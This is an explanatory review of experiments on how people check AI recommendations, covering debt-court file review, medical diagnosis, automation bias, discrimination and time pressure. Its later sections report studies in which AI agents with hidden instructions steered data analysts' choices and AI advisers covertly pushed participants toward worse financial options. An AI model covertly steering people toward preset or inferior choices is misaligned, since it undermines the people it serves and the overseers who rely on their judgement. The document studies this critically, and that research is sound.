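If a person sued over a debt does not respond, the court can rule against them without a trial, though it is supposed to check the paperwork first. This ruling is called a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 default judgments from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, all won by companies that buy unpaid debts. In 4 percent of the cases, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10 percent the amount should have been lower.

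The team built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to check each file against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, the assistant showed "satisfied" or "not satisfied", a short explanation, and quotations linked to highlighted passages in the file. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with files averaging about 55 pages, and had up to ten minutes per case (court staff average about four).

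Students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate, a gain of 5.3 percentage points, and spent 25.9 percent less time on each requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the four-year limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's name and address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
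| Every later owner of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The assistant was right about 93 percent of the time, so roughly 104 of the 1,428 recommendations that students saw were wrong. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of these. The researchers also found over-reliance in a small number of cases across the requirements, where assisted students followed wrong advice but unassisted students had judged correctly.

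The paper does not give an overall false alarm rate, but we can estimate it roughly from the table. Students with the assistant made about 14 fewer mistakes than the AI alone. If they caught between half and all of its 104 errors, they must also have rejected between about 38 and 90 of its correct recommendations, or 3 to 7 percent. The doctors in the simulation rejected 29 percent of correct recommendations. At that rate, the students would have done much worse than the AI alone, because so few of its recommendations were wrong. Instead, they did about one percentage point better, a difference that could be due to chance.

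Most of the students' gain over working alone came from raising fewer false alarms and had little to do with catching AI errors. The published rates imply that students wrongly judged about 144 requirements unsatisfied without the assistant and about 76 with it. The number of real defects they spotted rose less, from about 67 to 75 out of 89. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that accurate advice helps reviewers than that human review makes such advice safer.

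The students saved the most time on facts that could be anywhere in the file, such as the date of the last payment. They saved little time on the debtor's agreement, where they already knew which document to open. Worledge and colleagues suggest that assistants like this one will help most with tasks where checking an answer is quicker than finding it.

That fits the results, but the experiment didn't test the assistant without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed. Both groups also used a checklist, which the court does not normally use and which may have improved everyone's accuracy. The students were new to this kind of case and used the assistant for only one session. The team is planning a year-long study with the court.

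### The average across experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems were older and non-generative, and a person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of cases. The researchers measured differences in performance in standard deviations so they could compare different tasks. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

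The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73 percent accurate at two different tasks. People identified 81 percent of birds correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

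Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People may instead give their own opinion too much weight. That would do little harm when they are a better judge than the AI but a lot when they are worse, even if they were equally poor at spotting AI errors in both situations.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The results still match the 2024 pattern, although the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

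These averages measure overall performance and are weak evidence of how many errors people caught, because people can also do better than they would alone by following a more accurate AI without checking it.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn when the AI fails. They found that only ten of the 74 papers behind that average included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. When people got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, people and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. When people got both, the combination scored 0.30 above it, but this figure is based on 24 comparisons and its margin of error includes zero. None of the experiments compared people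 with and without feedback, so something else about the studies could explain the difference.

Feedback doesn't guarantee good checking either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians were given 21 written cases each. After every case, they won or lost points and learned whether the AI had been right. They still accepted half of the 748 wrong recommendations, although on average they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. They rejected 16 percent of the 680 correct recommendations.

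### Dermatologists who kept their first answer

People can also resist wrong advice by resisting nearly all advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a sliding scale from benign to malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers made the AI wrong on five images and told participants the AI was about 80 percent accurate.

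| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 99.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 86% |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 10% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 0.5% |

The dermatologists kept their correct answers 86 percent of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they ended up with the right answer only 10 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 64 to 65 percent. Adopting the AI's answer every time would have raised it to 79 percent.

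The 86 percent figure also excludes cases in which the dermatologist's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong. Across all cases with wrong advice, 51 percent of the dermatologists' first answers were right, but only 44 percent of their final answers were. The scoring was somewhat strict, because the researchers counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong, including ratings from dermatologists who were undecided.

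More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less. They were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI disagreed, but less likely to accept its correct advice. Dermatologists with more than five years' experience gained no more accuracy from the AI than their junior colleagues did.

### What the successes share

The good results may be partly due to the reviewers' expertise, errors that stood out, evidence they could check quickly, or a judgement they had already formed. Neither the intensive care simulation nor the court study deliberately varied any of these factors, so the evidence for each comes from comparisons within or between other experiments.

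Expertise is the factor with the most support, although researchers can't assign it at random. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) describes a survey in which 50 general practitioners judged skin lesions with a fictitious AI. When the AI was wrong, only 10 percent correctly disagreed with its diagnosis, and those who knew some dermatology did better. A review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, likewise found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice. But the dermatologists' results show that people who resist wrong advice can also resist good advice. Long experience isn't always necessary either, since the law students were beginners and still caught most of the assistant's errors in files that contained the answers.

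We can only infer how much it matters that an error stands out by comparing different experiments. In one, doctors stopped 83 percent of extreme doses. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on chest X-rays with seeded errors that were meant to be plausible. Participants without extra help rejected 51 percent of these errors. The participants and tasks were so different that we can't attribute the gap to the errors alone. A direct test would give similar reviewers the same patient with doses that were slightly, moderately and wildly wrong.

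Errors that an AI makes by itself may be harder to catch than planted ones because people are prone to the same mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In some consultations, a commercial AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56 percent of the time. When the assistant ran unseen, doctors still arrived at its wrong diagnosis 39 percent of the time. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance, and one of the researchers works for the assistant's developer. Even so, a doctor who would have made the same mistake as the assistant has little reason to question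 it, and tests with extreme planted errors don't reveal this limit on oversight.

Han and colleagues directly tested whether checkable evidence helps reviewers. Their 56 participants, who ranged from medical students to senior doctors, looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 X-rays, six of which the AI got wrong. Half the participants could open a card describing where to look on the image and which signs to look for. When the AI was wrong, this group looked back and forth between the AI's answer and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 for the others, and spent almost a second longer on the image. They rejected 56.5 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2 percent for the others. That difference is too small in an experiment of this size to show that the card improved their decisions.

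The card led people back to the evidence, whereas the explanations in the intensive care simulation mostly described the AI's reasoning. This difference may be why studies of explanations have had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Those gains may not come from better checking, because explanations may just make people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

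None of these experiments tested whether forming a judgement first helps reviewers catch errors. The intensive care doctors and the dermatologists recorded an answer before they saw the AI's. The law students saw the AI's advice from the start and still caught most of its mistakes, so a prior answer isn't essential. But the nurses and physicians in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues also saw the advice from the start, and they accepted half of the errors. A first answer gives reviewers something to compare the advice with. The dermatologists tended to be more confident when they were right, so an unsure reviewer has good reason to give the AI's answer more weight. Yet when the dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, their final answer was still wrong nine times out of ten.

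## When do reviewers accept wrong recommendations?

Doctors and medical students accepted wrong recommendations even when they had their own answer, in an experiment where the AI kept getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI.

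### A heart-sound AI that deteriorated

The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests. They then edited its answers so that it made one mistake in the first ten recordings, four in the second ten, five in the third ten and ten in the last ten. In the final block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half classified the sound and rated their confidence first, and could then revise their answer.

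| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11 to 20 | 60% | Above the AI's, below unaided participants' |
| 21 to 30 | 50% | Above the AI's, below unaided participants' |
| 31 to 40 | 0% | 58% |

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so final accuracy there is also the hit rate: participants rejected 58 percent of the wrong recommendations and accepted the rest. Anyone who noticed that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100 percent by reversing its recommendations. The recordings had not become harder, since participants who classified them before seeing the AI's answer were about as accurate in their first answers at the end as at the start.

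Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. The others must have sometimes overridden the AI without drawing any conclusion about it.

Doctors may struggle to notice when an AI becomes less accurate. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80 percent of the time, and the doctor and AI make mistakes independently. If the AI is 90 percent accurate, they will disagree on about 26 percent of recordings. If its accuracy drops to 60 percent, they will disagree on 44 percent. In a block of ten recordings, disagreements would rise from two or three to four or five, and nobody tells the doctor who was right. A doctor who believes the AI is 96 percent accurate should also expect to be the one who is wrong in six out of seven disagreements. It is therefore reasonable for the doctor to doubt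 their own judgment in any single disagreement, and only a growing number of disagreements gives them reason to suspect the AI.

Participants' ratings fit this account. Among those who classified first, confidence in their own initial answers had clearly dropped by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI's, but they call this finding exploratory.

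Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the final answers of participants who classified first were 52 percent correct, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The difference in how the two groups' results changed across the blocks was statistically significant, but each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the published figures indicates that the gap in the last block could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large benefit from deciding first, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

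Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. Either the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants failed the first standard because they scored 81 percent with an AI that scored 90 percent alone. In the later blocks they met the first standard but failed the second, because the AI had become so bad that they did worse with it than they could unaided. A fall from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases is an unusual malfunction. A slower or patchier decline might be even harder to notice, although real doctors would see the patient as well as a recording.

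### Mammograms after a run of good advice

The heart-sound participants had little experience of the AI and relied on what the researchers told them about it. In an older experiment, radiologists first saw a supposed AI perform well. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The supposed AI suggested a BI-RADS category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were right, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

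| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

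These percentages look worse than those from the heart-sound study partly because of the task. A doctor who rejects a wrong "normal" has only one other answer to choose, whereas a radiologist who rejects a wrong category can still pick another wrong one. The experiment also compared images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have read the same images alone. Everyone began with ten correct suggestions, and without a second group that saw errors from the beginning, we can't know how much that good start contributed to the results.

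*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as preliminary evidence that needs confirming. That seems right for the exact figures, but the direction of the effect is harder to doubt because it appeared at every level of experience.

### Wrong advice from language models

Unlike a suggested category, advice from a language model usually comes with fluent reasoning, which could expose a mistake or make it more persuasive. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

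Across all six cases, physicians given the flawed advice averaged 73 percent, and those given error-free advice averaged 85 percent. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where the advice was sound, the errors lowered the average score on the other three by about 23 points.

Sánchez counts this trial as evidence that physicians trained in AI can still be misled by bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice made the physicians do worse than they would have alone or only deprived them of the help that good advice would have given.

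Choudhury and colleagues also used advice written with a language model in their experiment, where nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Only ten of the 21 recommendations in each series were correct, yet participants accepted about two-thirds overall. They trusted the wrong ones about three-quarters of a point less on a seven-point scale, so they seem to have felt some unease without acting on it. As in the mammogram study, the first recommendations were correct, in this case the first four.

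That study's numbers are less certain for two reasons. The researchers counted 50 unrecorded responses as rejections, which may have made the participants look more careful than they were. They also recruited through an online panel without checking anyone's professional credentials.

### Discrimination that single cases conceal

In all these experiments, someone who knew enough could have identified each error by looking at the case, but discrimination often shows only across many decisions. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. They received recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

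The professionals followed the generic and fair AI systems equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. Using the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions, but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

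Equal acceptance rates for a discriminatory AI and a fair one are limited evidence that reviewers miss discrimination. The two AIs will make the same recommendation in many cases, because most applicants are clearly qualified or clearly not. Suppose they differ in one case in ten, and reviewers accept 60 percent of the discriminatory recommendations in those cases and 80 percent of all others. The overall acceptance rates would be 78 percent for the discriminatory AI and 80 percent for the fair one, a gap that an experiment could easily miss. The final decisions were still discriminatory, which is stronger evidence.

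Reviewers who oppose discrimination can still approve discriminatory recommendations if they see only a few cases. For example, a hiring AI might compare pairs of equally qualified men and women and recommend the man 60 percent of the time. Each recommendation is defensible because either candidate could do the job. A recruiter who reviews ten pairs has about a 63 percent chance of seeing the man recommended in six or more. If a fair system chose at random, the chance would still be about 38 percent, so the recruiter can learn very little from ten pairs. Someone with the records of a thousand pairs would spot the problem at once.

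The professionals sometimes accepted wrong recommendations for reasons other than failing to notice the problem. In interviews and workshops after the experiment, participants tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override recommendations. A loan officer might suspect that a recommendation is unfair but accept it because they think the bank would want it followed. An accuracy score doesn't show whether a reviewer accepted a recommendation for this reason or because they missed the problem.

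The professionals' own biases also influenced their decisions, about as much with an AI as without one. For gender, replacing the discriminatory system with the fair one changed the outcome more than asking people to supervise the discriminatory one, but neither approach worked for nationality.

### Choices with several defensible answers

Some professional choices have no wrong answer. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, the AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this assumption with 50 professional data analysts. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment in full.

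The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative. It ran an advisory service for farmers and wanted to know whether to extend it to everyone or close it. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts had farm records and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and usually took about an hour. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the five decisions they faced:

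| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time in farms with and without the service | Compare farms' levels after statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled in the service | All members |
| Weight of each farm | Equal | By production |
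| Final recommendation | Extend the service | Close it |

For each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, falsify nothing, and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts knew or guessed that it had these instructions.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They chose an option 86 percent of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14 percent when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. The coin flip that set the agent's recommendation therefore determined roughly 72 percent of the decisions. In the other 28 percent, the analysts would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured, and half of those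 choices matched the agent's by chance.

The agent's preference had a much weaker effect on the final recommendation, shifting it by 17 percentage points. A shift that large would arise by chance about seven times in a hundred if the preference had no influence, which falls just short of the usual standard of evidence. The analysts may have felt more responsible for the recommendation itself, or they may have had more information by then, because they had calculated an estimate and could compare it with the board's threshold.

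That estimate depended on the four earlier choices. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could move it by several percentage points, enough to cross the threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's assigned preferences on those four choices to predict whether an analyst would recommend extending or closing the service. They were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore weigh the final question independently and still reach an answer largely determined by the agent's randomly assigned preferences.

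People probably agreed so often in part because many had no view of their own. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the experiment, notes that in 77 percent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even analysts who had already taken a position changed it 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

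When the researchers later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts remembered their decisions mostly accurately, but they did not remember where their reasons had come from.

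The agent gave real arguments for reasonable options, so comparing this to mind control, as some press coverage did, is too strong. People who are persuaded by an argument can give it as their own reason and don't have to name whoever first suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. Either way, someone reading the justifications could not have known that another analyst, with a different coin flip, would have argued the opposite just as confidently.

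Anthropic's agent was instructed to take a side, unlike most agents. But when the researchers ran it without an assigned preference, it still was not neutral and picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. This is a modest weakness for a result this large, but it matters more for the borderline effect on the final recommendation.

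In September 2026, Sabour, Liu and colleagues published a separate experiment in which the hidden preference was for a worse option. The 233 participants rated options in everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) explains that one of four options was best, and that two of the three advisers had secret instructions to promote an inferior one. These two advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions. In those decisions, about 87 percent of participants called the adviser with only the secret instructions helpful, compared with 79 percent for the one that also used established persuasion techniques and almost 98 percent for the honest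 adviser. Participants evidently sensed some difference between the advisers, but not enough to protect them from the bad advice.

### What expertise protects against

Experts are best placed to catch errors that conflict with what they can see or already know. The intensive care doctors who stopped extreme overdoses had examined the patient and knew the normal range. The very experienced radiologists noticed more often than their juniors that an image looked less suspicious than its label implied. In both cases, expertise gave them an independent way to check the AI's output.

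Expertise is less useful when the AI gives reviewers no answer to compare with their own. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional readers examined mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they had the software. They may have taken an unmarked image as a sign that nothing was there. Experts may be more exposed to this error of omission because they could have found cancers that the software missed, while weaker readers would have missed many of them anyway.

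Expertise also offers little help in choosing between defensible options. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably changed how often Anthropic's analysts followed the agent. With only 50 participants, the researchers could have missed a modest protective effect. The analysts were also experts in statistical method, not farming, so they could know how to carry out both analyses correctly without knowing which one the board needed. An agricultural economist might have had firm views on whether a cooperative should care about yield per hectare or per unit of cost, and might have been harder to sway on that point.

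Experience also does not make people aware of anchoring, the pull of a first number or suggestion on their judgement. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the asking prices influenced their valuations as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted being influenced, while the agents mostly denied it and pointed to the features of the house or their professional judgement. An expert's sincere account of having checked a recommendation is therefore poor evidence that the check was independent.

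### Why following advice can be right

Following a reliable AI is a sensible policy, but it will sometimes lead a doctor to accept a wrong recommendation. An exercise that presented only those cases would make a good doctor look negligent. Following the AI becomes a mistake when the doctor has evidence that it is wrong about the current case or that it has become less accurate.

Some medical studies show the benefits of AI support. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists who screened with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure in which two radiologists read each image. Their reading workload fell by 44 percent, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds did not increase. With software that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies, doctors found at least one growth in 55 percent of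 patients, compared with 40 percent without it. It is not obvious that more resistance to the AI would have improved the results in either case.

Reviewers can also lose the benefit of good advice by rejecting it. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with access may have been careful to think for themselves, but they missed most of the improvement available to them. However, the trial used written cases, so it does not show that the model would have the same lead at the bedside.

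Anthropic's analysts may also have gained from using the agent. IT之家 reports serious flaws of method or coding in 6 percent of the analyses done with the agent and 55 percent of those done without it, and a median time of 65 minutes instead of 90. But the unaided group was only 11 people who had chosen not to use AI, and they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation, which weakens the comparison. Still, it would be odd to say an analyst failed by accepting a defensible option from an agent that may also have prevented coding errors.

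When analysts follow an agent's recommendations 86 percent of the time, people who read their reports can mistake the agent's influence for independent agreement. A board that hires three analysts may assume that their judgements are separate from the software's and treat their agreement as confirmation. Suppose many analysts used an agent with the same preferences, and each had an 86 percent chance of following it on each of the four technical choices, independently from one choice to the next. About 55 percent (0.86⁴) would make the same four choices, compared with one in 16 if each option were equally likely. Their reports would look like independent studies that agree, even though much of the agreement came from a single source. Herdağdelen and colleagues are particularly concerned about this in AI safety research, where the same models may help to shape the studies meant to check them.

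## What does time pressure do to checking?

A reviewer who could spot a wrong recommendation may not have time to look for it. A deadline can limit the time for one decision, as when a pathologist has ten seconds to judge a slide. A queue can limit the average time per case, so that a clerk can spend longer on one file only by rushing others. Some software also produces options faster than anyone can read them, however long the reviewer works.

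### Deadlines on single decisions

The clearest evidence that time pressure makes people accept bad advice comes from an experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). Online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens with the help of an AI. The screen showed everything they needed to check the AI's advice: each alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a valid but inferior one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time.

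In the main experiment, 316 participants worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. At zero, the numbers only turned red and went negative. Participants who saw the AI's answer straight away followed 41 percent of its wrong or inferior recommendations without the timers and 59 percent with them. Among those who gave their own answer first, the figure rose from 36 to 44 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

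Under time pressure, the average score fell only from 77 to 74 percent when people saw the AI's answer first. They followed bad advice 18 percentage points more often, but the AI gave bad advice on only 40 percent of the puzzles, so the increase affected about seven puzzles in every 100. Even on those, an inferior medicine earned half marks.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues found no clear increase (51 percent without timers, 56 percent with them). All participants alternated between five-minute sessions with and without timers, and after a timed session they kept working fast even without a timer. If employees behave the same way, giving them more time may not immediately restore careful checking.

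Experts under a strict countdown behaved differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, the same images with an AI. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model, accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

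In 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 38 times, 19 with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make these errors more frequent. It may have made them larger, because the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. But with only 19 cases on each side and a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance. Some of the reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since an expert who says 24 percent one day could say 26 percent two weeks later.

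The evidence is firmer that hurried experts relied more on the AI in general. Their average weight of advice, measured without regard to the direction of the change, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Moving further towards bad advice usually takes a person further from the truth, so one would expect larger errors under time pressure, though this experiment was too small to establish them.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds. Participants said whether the two faces belonged to the same person, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system that was right 92 percent of the time, and could then change their own. They changed their answer in 17.7 percent of trials when they had seen the photographs for two seconds and in 14.8 percent when they had seen them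 for ten.

The researchers found no significant evidence that people were more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong verdict when they had less time to look. However, the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to settle the question. The published figures imply that participants rejected fewer of the system's errors after two seconds than after ten, partly because their initial judgments of the faces were less accurate. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, had found no significant effects.

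Deadlines made people rely more on the AI in all three settings. But only the alien experiment clearly shows that people under deadlines accepted bad advice more often, and its participants were laypeople solving puzzles.

### Why hurried people lean on the AI

In all three experiments, people with an AI lost less accuracy to hurry than people without one. The last row measures error, so lower numbers are better there:

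| Task | Alone, more time | Alone, less time | With AI, more time | With AI, less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien prescriptions, average score | 66% | 51% | 77% | 74% |
| Face matching, accuracy | 68% | 63% | 80% | 78% |
| Tumour cells, average error in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Hurried people with an AI did better than unhurried people without one. Without advice, professionals can become much less accurate under a time limit. In *The PERFORM Study*, the accuracy of trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology fell from 73 to 50 percent. Reviewers need their own judgement to check an AI's recommendations. When hurry weakens that judgement, they have more reason to follow an accurate AI but are less likely to notice when it is wrong.

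Time pressure pushes people towards the AI's answer in some experiments but not in others, and the difference may be what they see first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compares two earlier experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed people the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues had people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to the answer they started with, whether it was the AI's or their own. The face-matching participants also decided first, but time pressure moved them towards the AI, probably because their brief look at the faces left them with a weak first answer, which they then had unlimited time to change.

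Extra time may also make people more sceptical without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated longer rejected more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers did not control how long people took, so some may have been slow because they already disagreed with the advice.

On longer jobs, people under pressure hand over more of the work itself. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded each developer's screen and keystrokes, and used software to estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the share of those steps that the AI saved:

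offloading score = (estimated steps without AI − actual steps) ÷ estimated steps without AI

A developer who took 55 steps to do what would otherwise take 100 has a score of 0.45. The average was 0.45 in the one-hour group and 0.31 in the four-hour group. The score measures reliance on the AI. It doesn't directly measure missed errors, because the researchers planted none. But developers with higher scores generally knew less about how their finished program worked when the researchers quizzed them, which would make a fault harder to find. The exceptions were developers who had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task.

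### Four minutes for 55 pages

Countdowns are convenient for experimenters, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many specimens to get through. Border officers face similar pressure from the line of people waiting, and Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger.

Worledge and colleagues estimate that research attorneys spend four minutes on an average case at the Los Angeles court that grants default judgments against people sued over debts. They based the estimate on the number of weekly requests and the staff hours available. In those four minutes, an attorney has to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages. That allows 4.4 seconds per page if the attorney reads the whole file, or less than 20 seconds per requirement if the attorney goes straight to the requirements.

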